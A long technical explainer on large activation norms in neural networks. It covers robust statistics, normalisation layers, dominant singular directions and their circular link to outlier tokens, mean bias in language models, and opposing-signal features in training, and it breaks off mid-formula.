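# Large activation norms as a sign of unusual inputs to neural networks, and their link to dominant directions

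## Activation norms, typical values and unusual inputs

The activation norm is the length of the vector that a neural network computes for an input at one of its layers. At a given layer, most inputs give vectors of roughly similar length, but a few give vectors many times longer. This happens with almost any sentence in LLaMA2-7B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector per token at each layer. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, found that at the second layer the vector of the first token in a text has an average norm of 932.25, about twenty times the average of 46.88 for ordinary tokens.

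In LLaMA2-7B, an activation vector with a very large norm appears at the first token of the text, almost whatever that token is. A large norm therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the input is rare, unlike the training data, or planted by an attacker. Very long vectors also tend to share a direction, so the study of norms overlaps with the study of a layer's dominant directions, which researchers often compute as singular vectors (the input and output directions that a matrix pairs up).

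### Vectors and their lengths

An activation vector x with d coordinates has two common norms. The L2 or Euclidean norm is its ordinary length, √(x₁² + … + x_d²). The L1 norm is the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, |x₁| + … + |x_d|. For the vector (3, −4), the L2 norm is 5 and the L1 norm is 7. "Norm" below means the L2 norm unless otherwise stated.

The choice between the L1 and L2 norms matters because the L2 norm squares each coordinate, which gives large coordinates most of the weight. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded a median coordinate size of about 0.2 in LLaMA2-7B and a largest coordinate of 2,622. An artificial vector with 4,096 coordinates, the width of that model, each 0.2 in size, has an L1 norm of 819 and an L2 norm of 12.8. Changing one coordinate to 2,622 raises the L1 norm about fourfold, to 3,441, but raises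 the L2 norm about 205-fold, to 2,622, almost all of which comes from that coordinate.

Researchers measure the norms of three kinds of object. In an image classifier, they usually measure the norm of the final feature vector, which the last layer combines with one set of weights per class to produce the class scores. Each image has one such vector and so one feature norm.

Each block of a convolutional network outputs a feature map, a grid with a value at each position for every pattern the block has learned to detect. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the norm of this map to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. It chooses which block to use by comparing the norms for familiar images with the norms for artificial "unfamiliar" images made from them, so the choice needs no real unfamiliar data.

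In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the norm is that of a token's hidden state, a vector to which each layer adds its output. Image transformers work the same way, with patches of a picture in place of tokens. A text of 4,000 tokens has 4,000 norms at every layer, so reducing them to a single number means choosing the maximum, the average or the norm at one position. A very large norm at one token is therefore weak evidence about the text as a whole.

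### What counts as typical

A norm of 932 means little without knowing the model's typical values, which differ enormously between models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found that the largest single activation ranges from the hundreds in some recent open models to about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B-it, even among models of comparable size. In the image model DINOv2, according to *SinkPruner* (2026), most patch tokens have norms between 0 and 100, and 2.37% exceed 150. Other image encoders have quite different ranges, so a fixed cut-off would have to be recalibrated for each one. The typical value must come from the same model and layer, and is usually the median over a batch.

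The median is preferable to the mean because a single extreme norm can shift the mean a lot while barely affecting the median. Suppose a batch has the norms 42, 44, 45, 46, 47, 47, 48, 49, 51 and 51. If the last one changes to 932, the mean rises from 47 to 135.1, while the median stays at 47.

| | Original batch | Last norm changed to 932 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 47.0 | 135.1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.9 | 280.0 |
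| Median | 47 | 47 |
| Median absolute deviation (scaled) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean of the second batch is not close to any of its values. The median doesn't change, because it depends only on the middle values. The corresponding measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their median. Statisticians multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve.

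An outlier also distorts the statistics used to detect it. The usual z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and the value 932 has inflated both, so its own z-score is only 2.85. No z-score among n values can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 here, so even a norm of 932 million would score no higher. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give a more extreme example of five length measurements, one with a misplaced decimal point. The wrong value has a z-score of 1.79, below the customary cut-off of 2.5. Replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the MAD raises its score to 1,277.5, and that of 932 to about 298.

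Rousseeuw and Hubert measure robustness by the breakdown value, the smallest share of corrupted data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. In large samples it is 0% for the mean and the standard deviation, and about 50% for the median and the MAD. *LaRA* (2026), a method for detecting contaminated training data from a model's internal representations, uses the MAD because even its clean reference pool may contain atypical samples. The median and the MAD are somewhat less precise than the mean and the standard deviation when the data are Gaussian. Also, if most of a batch is unusual, the median describes the unusual inputs.

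Excluding high-norm tokens can affect results. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measures how well sparse autoencoders, tools that rebuild activations from a small number of learned components, reconstruct the activations of five language models. It drops every token whose squared norm exceeds 20 times the layer's median squared norm (a norm about 4.5 times the median). This rule removes at most 0.4% of tokens in four of the models, yet in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B those few tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error.

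Sun, Chen and colleagues define a massive activation as a single coordinate larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median coordinate size. This median is taken over coordinates, whereas the batch median norm is taken over whole vectors. Chen and colleagues used a version of this test that takes the median within one token, and found massive activations in 20 of 24 recent open models. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not meet the test despite a peak of 7,968, because the same token's other coordinates were also large. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the threshold at 1,000 times the mean absolute value. In the artificial vector above, the outlier itself would raise that threshold from 200 to 840.

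### How normalisation layers hide a large norm

Most modern networks contain layers that rescale activations, and the type of layer decides whether a long vector stays long. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, treat each coordinate separately. During training the layer subtracts that coordinate's mean over the batch, μ, divides by its standard deviation, σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

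y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

After training, μ and σ are constants, so the layer scales and shifts each coordinate by fixed amounts. An unusually long input vector generally produces an unusually long output vector. The constants describe the training data, and *ReAct* (2021) attributes abnormally strong activations on unfamiliar images partly to the mismatch between these constants and the statistics of those images.

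Layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced, takes the mean and standard deviation over the coordinates of a single vector. RMS normalisation, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, drops the mean and only rescales:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x/‖x‖

Every output has length √d before it is multiplied by a learned gain, which is the same for all inputs. In a model of width 4,096, that length is 64 for both the token with norm 47 and the token with norm 932. Multiplying one input vector by ten does not change the output of either method, but it does change the output of batch normalisation. Ioffe and Szegedy had considered normalising within single examples but decided against it because it discards the absolute scale of the activations.

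*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the Llama and Qwen families, each transformer block receives a normalised copy of the hidden state and adds its output to the unnormalised original. A large norm can therefore persist in the hidden state through most of the network, even though each block receives only the vector's direction, at a standard length. When a handful of coordinates make up nearly all of the length, dividing by the norm shrinks the rest almost to zero, so different tokens with large norms become nearly the same input. Anyone measuring norms has to record the hidden state before the normalisation step, because RMS normalisation gives all vectors the same length before the gain is applied.

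### Four meanings of "unusual"

An input can be unusual because it comes from outside the training distribution. For a classifier trained on photographs of objects, such photographs are in-distribution (ID) and a plain black image is out-of-distribution (OOD). *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that black and single-colour images often produce small activations and short feature vectors, presumably because they contain so little variation. Flagging only inputs with large norms could therefore miss these images. It could also flag normal inputs by mistake. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) notes that a perfect image of a cat could count as OOD merely because its feature norm is unusually high.

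Inputs that are rare within the training distribution can also produce extreme activations. *Filtered Batch Normalization* (Horváth and Al-afandi, 2020) examined one randomly chosen unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Fifty-one images drove the unit more than 14 standard deviations above its mean, and all 51 showed people with masks. A Gaussian variable would go beyond even 7 standard deviations only about once in 390 billion draws. The 51 images come from the same collection as the others, so they are rare but in-distribution. The measurement covers only one coordinate, and the norm of the whole vector may have moved much less. Such images also cause problems during training, because their extreme values distort the mean and variance that batch normalisation computes. About one in every 61 batches of 16 images would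 contain such an image. The paper's remedy is to discard extreme values and compute both statistics again.

Poisoned examples are unusual in their origin. An attacker might add several hundred photographs of dogs to the training set, each with a small yellow square in one corner and the label "cat", so that the trained model classifies anything with a yellow square as a cat. Each photograph is almost ordinary. The network has trained on these photographs, so they are hardly out-of-distribution, and they need not be rare either, since several hundred share the same pattern. Being poisoned does not by definition give an example a large or small activation norm.

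The first token of a text usually has a large activation norm because of its position, not because the token is unusual. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models and found that over 98% of tokens produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so in later positions. The few exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, so a first token is more unusual if it lacks a large norm.

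### Measuring how well a norm separates inputs

To test a norm as a detector, researchers compute it for a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs and measure how well it separates the two sets. They generally report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, so random guessing scores 50%. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. By convention ID is the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID.

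Suppose 20 ID images have the feature norms 18, 24 and every whole number from 26 to 43, and five OOD images have the norms 10, 15, 20, 25 and 45. The ID norms are mostly larger, so the detector treats small norms as unusual and accepts every image at or above a threshold. A threshold of 24 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five OOD images, those at 25 and 45, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC compares every OOD image with every ID image. The OOD image has the smaller norm in 77 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 77%.

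If the detector instead treats a large norm as unusual, it accepts norms up to 42, which again lets in 19 ID images, along with four of the five OOD images. FPR95 rises to 80% and AUROC falls to 23%. A third rule could reject norms far from the ID median of 33.5 in either direction. On these numbers, it would wrongly accept only the OOD image with a norm of 25, for an FPR95 of 20%.

Real detectors vary about as widely. Müller and Hein report that one standard method, which measures the distance of a feature vector from the class averages, had an FPR95 of 58.2% with one ImageNet model and 31.3% with another on the same set of OOD images. They also show that the common belief that OOD images typically have smaller feature norms does not hold for models in general. Choosing whether to flag small or large norms therefore means making an assumption about the particular network. A wrong choice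 would show up as an AUROC well below 50%, but measuring the AUROC requires labelled OOD examples.

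## Dominant directions and their arithmetic link to the norm

Researchers call a direction dominant if activations have much larger components along it than along any other direction, or if a layer amplifies it much more than any other. They compute these directions from several matrices, which can give perpendicular directions even for the same data. The statement that long activation vectors lie along "the dominant direction" is therefore ambiguous unless the matrix is specified.

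### Directions computed from many activations

Suppose the rows of a matrix X are n activation vectors from the same layer. The simplest candidate is the direction of their average, the mean activation x̄. Most of the others come from singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each right singular vector vᵢ is a unit vector with one entry per coordinate, so it is a direction in the space of activations. Each left singular vector uᵢ is a unit vector with one entry per row, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. A direction's energy is the sum of the rows' squared projections onto it. The energy of v₁ is σ₁², and no other direction has more.

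Before finding directions, principal component analysis (PCA) centres the data by subtracting the mean row from every row. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the components as new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The top principal component is the top right singular vector of the centred matrix.

Centring can change the dominant direction completely. The four vectors (10, 3), (10, −3), (10, 1) and (10, −1) have mean (10, 0). The first axis has an energy of 400 and the second has 20, so the top singular vector of the uncentred matrix lies along the first axis, which is also the mean direction. After centring, every first coordinate is zero, so the top principal component lies along the second axis. For the two vectors (5, 1) and (−5, 1), the mean points along the second axis, while the top principal component and the top uncentred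 singular vector both lie along the first.

The uncentred matrix can follow either the mean or the spread because its energy has two parts. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, start from the identity

XᵀX = X_cᵀX_c + n x̄x̄ᵀ

where X_c is the centred matrix. Their result on when the mean wins amounts to a guarantee about the angle between x̄ and v₁:

cos² ≥ 1 − (σ²_max − σ²_min) / (n‖x̄‖²)

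Here σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the centred matrix. For the four vectors above, the guarantee is 1 − 20/400 = 0.95, which means a cosine of at least about 0.975 (the true value is 1). To meet the condition, the length of the mean has to be large compared with the spread around it. Kim and You suggest that the condition becomes easier to meet as n grows, but σ²_max usually grows in proportion to n as well, so more data from the same source would not help much.

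In practice, the top uncentred direction often lies close to the direction of the mean. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the two were almost collinear in its experiments. The second uncentred direction then corresponds to the first principal component, as in the example with four vectors.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces work on such directions back to Mu and Viswanath, who observed in 2018 that trained word vectors share a dominant mean direction and a few top principal components. These reflected a word's frequency more than its meaning, and removing them improved results on tasks that used the vectors. Anisotropy, the concentration of vectors in a few directions, varies greatly between models. Among the six recent language models that *Kronecker Embeddings* compares, GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic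 model.

The mean direction sometimes lies almost along a single coordinate axis. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found this in wav2vec2, a speech model. In every layer after the input, the highest coordinate mean was several orders of magnitude larger than the second-highest.

There is no obvious reason for a few coordinates of a transformer's hidden state to take extreme values, because a random unit vector in d dimensions has entries of size about 1/√d. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a 200-million-parameter model in which the hidden state and the layers used different coordinate systems. The extreme coordinates appeared inside the layers but not in the hidden state, and the model performed about as well as one without this change. They suspect that the cause is Adam, the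 usual training algorithm, because it rescales each weight's update separately, but they did not prove it. Rotating the coordinates can remove a massive activation, but it leaves every norm and singular value unchanged.

### Directions computed from a layer or a single input

A layer's weight matrix W also has singular vectors, which don't depend on the data. Its top right singular vector is the unit input x that W stretches most, and its top left singular vector is the direction of the output Wx. The two can be perpendicular. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 5) and (1, 0) turns (0, 1) into (5, 0), so its top right singular vector lies along the second axis, its top left one lies along the first, and its top singular value is 5. In a matrix of activations, however, directions in activation space are always the right singular vectors, because the left ones have one entry per row.

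Transformer layers are not linear, so Wang and colleagues approximate each one with a matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, the leading left singular vector of the second layer is within 6.05 degrees of the average direction of the model's high-norm tokens. The leading right singular vector of that layer's feed-forward part is the trigger direction, the input component that sharply increases the output norm.

The last kind of dominant direction is computed from a single input. The activations for a text form a matrix with one row per token, and those for an image form a feature map that can be written as a matrix with one row per position. The direction is the leading right singular vector of this matrix, so it differs from input to input. Some detectors of unfamiliar images remove the component along this direction from each feature map before they compute a score.

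| Direction | Source | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Average of many vectors | The offset that the vectors share |
| Top principal component | Many vectors minus their mean | The widest spread around the mean |
| Top right singular vector, uncentred | Many vectors as they are | The most energy, from offset and spread together |
| Top right singular vector of a layer | The layer's weights | The input that the layer amplifies most |
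| Top left singular vector of a layer | The layer's weights | The output that this input produces |
| Top right singular vector of one input | Its tokens or positions | The direction with the most energy within that input |

### How the norm depends on a projection

For any unit direction v, an activation vector h splits into a part along v and a remainder:

h = s v + r

The number s is the projection of h onto v, and r is perpendicular to v. By Pythagoras' theorem,

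‖h‖² = s² + ‖r‖²

This holds for every direction, dominant or not. Whether the norm and the projection rise and fall together across inputs depends on how much each of the two terms varies. If s and r are independent, the covariance of ‖h‖² with s² is simply Var(s²), and the variance of ‖h‖² is Var(s²) + Var(‖r‖²). The correlation is therefore

corr(‖h‖², s²) = √( Var(s²) / (Var(s²) + Var(‖r‖²)) )

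Suppose h has 1,000 dimensions and r consists of 999 independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1. Then Var(‖r‖²) = 2 × 999 = 1,998. If s is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then Var(s²) = 2σ⁴. The correlation between s² and ‖h‖² is √(2/2,000), or about 0.03, when σ = 1, and √(20,000/21,998), or about 0.95, when σ = 10.

| Standard deviation of s | Average share of squared norm along v | Correlation of squared norm with s² |
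|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 28.6% | 1.00 |

A direction can contribute a small part of the squared norm and still explain most of its variation across inputs. At σ = 10, v accounts for 9% of the average squared norm but 91% of the variance in the squared norm. The other 999 coordinates contribute more in total, but the sum of their squares is nearly the same for every input.

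A direction can also hold most of the energy without contributing to differences in norm. In the four-vector example, the mean direction holds 95% of the energy, but every vector has the same projection of 10 onto it, so the differences in norm come entirely from the other axis. However, even a little variation around a large offset affects the norm. If s has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of only 1, the correlation between ‖h‖² and s² is about 0.80, compared with 0.03 when the mean is zero.

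The squared norm can correlate strongly with s² but not with the signed projection s. If s is symmetric about zero, an input with s = 20 gains as much length as one with s = −20, and the covariance of s with s² is zero. A scatter plot of norm against s would show a U shape, which the correlation coefficient would not reflect. In the example with σ = 10, the squared norm has a correlation of 0.95 with s² and 0 with s. If s instead has a mean of 30 and the same standard deviation, nearly all projections are positive, and the correlation with s is about 0.97. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so this correlation could also be −0.97. Plotting the norm against |s| avoids both the U shape and the arbitrary sign.

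Real activations can also violate the independence assumption. For example, RMS normalisation gives every vector the same length before the learned gain is applied, so a larger s² means a smaller ‖r‖². The norm is then constant and cannot correlate with anything.

Some inputs may instead produce vectors that are longer in all directions at once. Suppose half of a set of Gaussian vectors in 1,000 dimensions are three times as long as the other half. The squared norm then has a correlation of about 0.4 with the squared projection onto any direction, even a random one. The correlation for the dominant direction is therefore informative only if it clearly exceeds the correlation for random directions.

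### When an outlier sets its own direction

A direction computed from activations depends on all the rows, including the unusual ones. For example, 1,000 vectors of unit-variance noise in 1,000 dimensions each have a norm of about 32. A direction chosen in advance has an energy of about 1,000, but the strongest direction, which SVD computes, has more. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) gives a limit for large noise matrices. By that limit, the largest singular value here is about √1,000 + √1,000, and its square, the energy, is about 4,000.

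If we now replace one row with a vector of norm 100, that vector contributes 10,000 to the energy along its own direction, and the other rows add about 1,000. Noise alone can supply only about 4,000 in any one direction, so the top singular vector must lie close to the outlier. Finding that the longest vector aligns with the dominant direction would then be circular, because that vector largely determined the direction.

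Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also calculate how closely the top singular vector aligns with the added vector. If one noise row in this example gets an extra vector of length 100, the top energy rises to about 12,100 and the squared cosine between the two vectors is about 0.90. For a length of 50, the squared cosine is 0.60. Below a length of about 32, the noise dominates and the squared cosine is close to zero. The threshold for n rows in d dimensions is a squared length of √(nd), so a single outlier must be longer to affect the top direction in a larger sample. With 100,000 rows, the threshold length would be 100.

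An outlier with a large enough norm can distort the top principal component, however large the sample. *Cauchy robust principal component analysis* (2022) proves that an outlier's influence on this component, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, has no upper bound as the outlier's norm grows.

The same pull can make outliers hard to detect by their large remainder r. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe the spectra of 180 archaeological glass vessels, measured at 750 wavelengths. Ordinary PCA did not reveal the outliers because they had tilted the fitted directions towards themselves. A robust version of PCA exposed many of them. Spherical PCA, a simple robust method, rescales all vectors to the same length around a robust centre before finding directions, so long vectors get no extra weight.

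In language models the circularity is severe. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a lower bound for the matrix of one text's tokens:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

M is the squared norm of the first token, R is the sum of the other tokens' squared norms, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the others align with the first. Even if α is zero, the top direction holds at least M/(M + R) of the total energy.

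In the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, the first token's activation norm is about 20 times that of ordinary tokens. If all the other tokens had the average norm, this bound would be 80% in a 100-token text and 28% in a 1,000-token text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound is nearly exact in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, where the top singular value approximately equals the first token's norm.

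They also tested the dependence directly in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token. That token's norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens. The entropy of the energy across directions, which is low when a few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, so the top direction's dominance had depended on the norm of that one token.

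### Estimating the direction on separate data

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they used the same brain scans to choose a region and to measure the effect in it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) calls this "double dipping" and argues that it distorts the results. In a simulation by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, using the same data to define the region made a true difference of zero appear significant (p < 0.01). Using independent data removed the distortion. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* says that removing "outliers" by a criterion chosen after seeing the data can also be circular.

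For activations, the remedy is to compute the direction on one set of inputs and the projections on another. In the example with 1,000 rows, the outlier of norm 100 has a projection of almost 100 onto the direction it helped set. A new vector of norm 100 in an unrelated direction would have a projection of only about 3, since 100/√1,000 ≈ 3.2. If new long vectors also have projections near 100, they do share a direction.

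The split should separate whole texts or images, because tokens from the same text are not independent. Even then, the split doesn't remove a pattern that occurs in both halves. First tokens have large activation norms in almost every text, so a direction estimated on one half would also fit the first tokens in the other. That would show that the direction is stable, not that those tokens are unusual. The same holds for several hundred poisoned images with a common trigger. The spectral signatures method relies on such a shared direction when it looks for poisoned examples by their projection onto a top singular vector.

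Another option is to take the direction from the weights. Wang and colleagues compared a direction from the layer's linear approximation with the observed activations and found that they were 6.05 degrees apart. This match is hard to explain as circularity, since the direction came from the weights. By comparison, two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA2-7B are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular.

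### The mean direction in a language model

A dominant direction can also come from an offset that nearly all tokens share. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) projected each token's activation in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, onto the mean of all tokens in the activation matrix. Late in training, at the input to the feed-forward block of layer 27, nearly all the projections had the same sign, and the mean had a cosine of nearly 0.99 with the top right singular vector of the uncentred activations. Layer 0 showed the same pattern after 10,000 training steps, and more strongly after 170,000.

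Cao and colleagues explain the alignment by writing the mean in terms of the singular vectors:

x̄ = Σᵢ (σᵢ/n) (sum of the entries of uᵢ) vᵢ

The mean points nearly along v₁ if σ₁ is large and the entries of u₁ mostly have the same sign, so that they don't cancel. In the four-vector example, the entries of u₁ are all ½ and those of u₂ add up to zero, so the mean points exactly along v₁.

When rows are projected onto their own mean, the projections tend to share a sign even without a real offset, because each row pulls the mean slightly towards itself. In 1,000 dimensions, about 84% of the projections are positive for 1,000 rows of pure noise, but only about 54% are for 100,000 rows. Near-uniform signs over a large batch of tokens therefore point to a real offset.

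The signs of the projections also help to rule out a single token with a large norm as the cause. If one of the 1,000 noise rows had a norm of 3,000, the mean would have a cosine of about 0.95 with the top singular vector, but only about 62% of the other rows would have positive projections. Such a token is also an unlikely explanation at the input to a feed-forward block, because blocks in the Qwen family receive normalised vectors. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the top direction to a different cause, but they studied hidden states before normalisation, where one token's norm can dominate.

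Cao and colleagues propose that the offset starts with frequent words, whose vectors dominate the average input. Activation functions that suppress negative values then produce outputs with a positive average even from inputs that average zero, and each layer adds its shift to the hidden state. A small shift in many coordinates makes a long vector. For example, a shift of 0.5 in each of 1,024 coordinates gives a norm of 16.

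The mean also accounts for many of the largest individual values. Cao and colleagues took the top 0.1% of entries by size and split each into contributions from the mean, the strongest 1% of centred directions, and the rest. In the shallow layers, the mean was already the largest contributor after 10,000 training steps. In deeper layers, the strongest centred directions still contributed more at that point, but the mean contributed more by 170,000 steps. Ordinary tokens share this mean, so in this model a large projection onto it would be a poor sign of an unusual input.

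The offset matters for training with 4-bit numbers, where the largest value in a block sets the scale for all the others. Subtracting the mean first reduced the extra training loss, relative to 16-bit training, from 2.70% to 1.19% in Qwen3-0.6B and from 1.03% to 0.81% in a Qwen3 model with 7 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues measured signs and alignment only in Qwen3-0.6B, and they leave other architectures and data to future work.

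## Why some inputs produce much larger activations than others

An offset shared by nearly all tokens lengthens their activation vectors, so it can't explain why a few inputs produce much longer vectors than the rest. An input similar to the training data can still produce an unusually long vector because its values are larger or because it contains a strong feature that few training examples have. In some untrained networks, the layers themselves push the activations of one input in each batch far from the others.

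### Input scale in ReLU networks

Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For any α ≥ 0,

ReLU(αx) = α ReLU(x)

Doubling the input to a weight matrix or a ReLU doubles its output, so in a network made only of these, doubling the input doubles every activation in every layer. For example, a layer whose matrix has rows (1, −1) and (2, 1) turns the input (1, 3) into (−2, 5), and ReLU turns that into (0, 5). The input (2, 6) gives (0, 10). The output vector's norm and its projection onto any direction double, while its own direction stays the same.

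This rule does not hold when layers add biases, which are constants added to their outputs, as most layers do. With a bias of 5 on the second unit, the two outputs become (0, 10) and (0, 15), so the norm rises by only 50%. Batch normalisation has a similar effect after training, because it also adds constants. Layer normalisation and RMS normalisation remove the scale of their input.

An image's scale is roughly its contrast. Preprocessing usually subtracts an average colour from each pixel, so doubling an image's contrast around that colour doubles the input vector. A high-contrast photograph of a cat can therefore have a larger feature norm than a low-contrast one, even though both are ordinary photographs.

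Uniform images often yield small activations, even when they are bright. Many filters in the early layers compare neighbouring pixels. A filter with weights (1, −1) gives 4 for the pixels (5, 1), but 0 for both (5, 5) and (100, 100). This may explain the short feature vectors that Müller and Hein found for many black and single-colour images. Other filters respond to colour itself. Their weights don't cancel on a uniform patch, so a plain block of the right colour can produce a large activation.

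### A strong feature in few training examples

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, found such a case while studying how individual examples affect training. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. At each step they recorded each image's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and picked the images whose loss had risen or fallen most in the preceding step.

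These images fell into pairs of groups. Both groups in a pair shared a strong visible feature but had different labels, so a step that reduced the loss on one group increased it on the other. Rosenfeld and Risteski call such features opposing signals. A blue background, for instance, usually means a plane in CIFAR-10, but some images of other classes have one too. The pairs that dominated later in training involved more complex features:

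| Shared feature | Labels in the two groups | Training steps plotted |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour, such as sky | Plane or another class | 0–60 |
| Lots of red | Car or another class | 110–170 |
| Wheels and headlights | Car or truck | 2,750–2,810 |
| Grass texture | Frog or another class | 3,080–3,140 |

Rosenfeld and Risteski separated the groups by eye and kept twenty images in each, a number they call arbitrary. To address concerns about cherry-picking, they also print the unsorted images for three architectures. The same alternation appeared in GPT-2, an early language model. One pair of groups there consisted of texts where a colon comes before either a new line or the word "the".

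The images were selected by changes in their loss, not by their activation norms. The selected images had much larger gradients than random training images (the gradient is the direction of weight change that increases the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of increase). To get evidence about norms, Rosenfeld and Risteski passed a plain sky-coloured block through the ResNet-18 as it trained. The synthetic image excluded other features that a photograph of the sky might contain.

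Over the 5,000 steps plotted, the block's feature norm rises fast and then slowly decays, apart from a temporary rise near step 3,000. The average norm over the data stays lower. Between steps 27 and 30, the block's predicted class swings towards or away from "plane" with each step.

The scale of the plots reaches about 40 for red and green blocks, but only about 14 for white and black blocks and 10 for a photograph that is mostly grass. In VGG-11, another image classifier, the norms also rose quickly and then fell, though they fell less. The sky-coloured block is uniform but has a large norm, so whether uniform images tend to produce small activations depends on the colour, the network and the stage of training.

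Rosenfeld and Risteski explain the early rise by what an untrained network can already detect. It has no features for the subtle differences between birds and planes, but it responds to large areas of blue. Predicting "plane" for blue images reduces the loss fastest, so training strengthens the response to blue, while random variation unrelated to the label fades.

"Few examples" here means few examples of one of the network's own features, and the inputs may still look regular. Rosenfeld and Risteski also trained a small network to fit a curve through evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. No point was an outlier in the ordinary sense, yet two neighbouring groups between −1 and −0.5 showed the same opposition. Some internal units apparently affected the output strongly only for inputs in that range.

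### Why the learning rate affects the norm

The later decay depends on sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the weight direction where it curves most. If that curvature is λ and the learning rate is η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along this direction by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ = 1.5, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum but get closer to it with each step. When ηλ = 2.1, the factor is −1.1, so they overshoot and end up farther away each time. Sharpness often rises during training until ηλ is close to 2 and then stays near that level, a regime called the edge of stability.

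A small example shows how this limits a feature's size. Let s > 0 be the size of the sky feature and w the weight with which the classifier uses it to favour "plane". The predicted probability of "plane" is then σ(ws), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If half the sky images are planes, the best choice is w = 0, and the average loss has these derivatives:

curvature in w at w = 0: s²/4

slope in s: w(σ(ws) − ½)

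Doubling the feature's size s quadruples the curvature. Gradient descent becomes unstable once ηs²/4 exceeds 2, which happens at s ≈ 8.9 for a learning rate of 0.1 and at s ≈ 89 for 0.001. Once w starts to swing around zero, the loss has a positive slope in s whether w is positive or negative. With s = 3, for example, the slope is about 0.45 at both w = 1 and w = −1. Each swing therefore makes the next step shrink the feature, whichever group the swing favoured. At w = 0 the slope is zero, so nothing in this example stops the rest of training from enlarging the feature.

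Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, never overshoots, so w can stay balanced while s keeps growing. Rosenfeld and Risteski approximated it by training VGG-11 with a learning rate at least 20 times smaller than the 0.1 used in a comparison run. The two runs behaved almost identically until the comparison run reached the edge of stability. After that, the norms of the plain colour blocks slowly decayed under ordinary gradient descent but kept growing under gradient flow. The Adam optimiser reduced such norms quickly in the ResNet-18. The same image can therefore have a large norm in one network and a moderate one in another with the same architecture and training data.

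### What the two theorems prove

Rosenfeld and Risteski also analysed a two-layer linear network. Each input has an ordinary part x with d₁ coordinates and an opposing part x_o with d₂ coordinates. The opposing part is zero except in a small share p of examples, where its coordinates are all √(α/(p d₂)) or all −√(α/(p d₂)), with equal probability, so its length is √(α/p). With α = 100 and p = 1%, that length is 100, whereas an ordinary part with 100 coordinates of unit variance has a length of about 10.

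The target y and the network's output f are

y = βᵀx + (sum of the absolute values of x_o)/√d₂

f = c(bᵀx + b_oᵀx_o)

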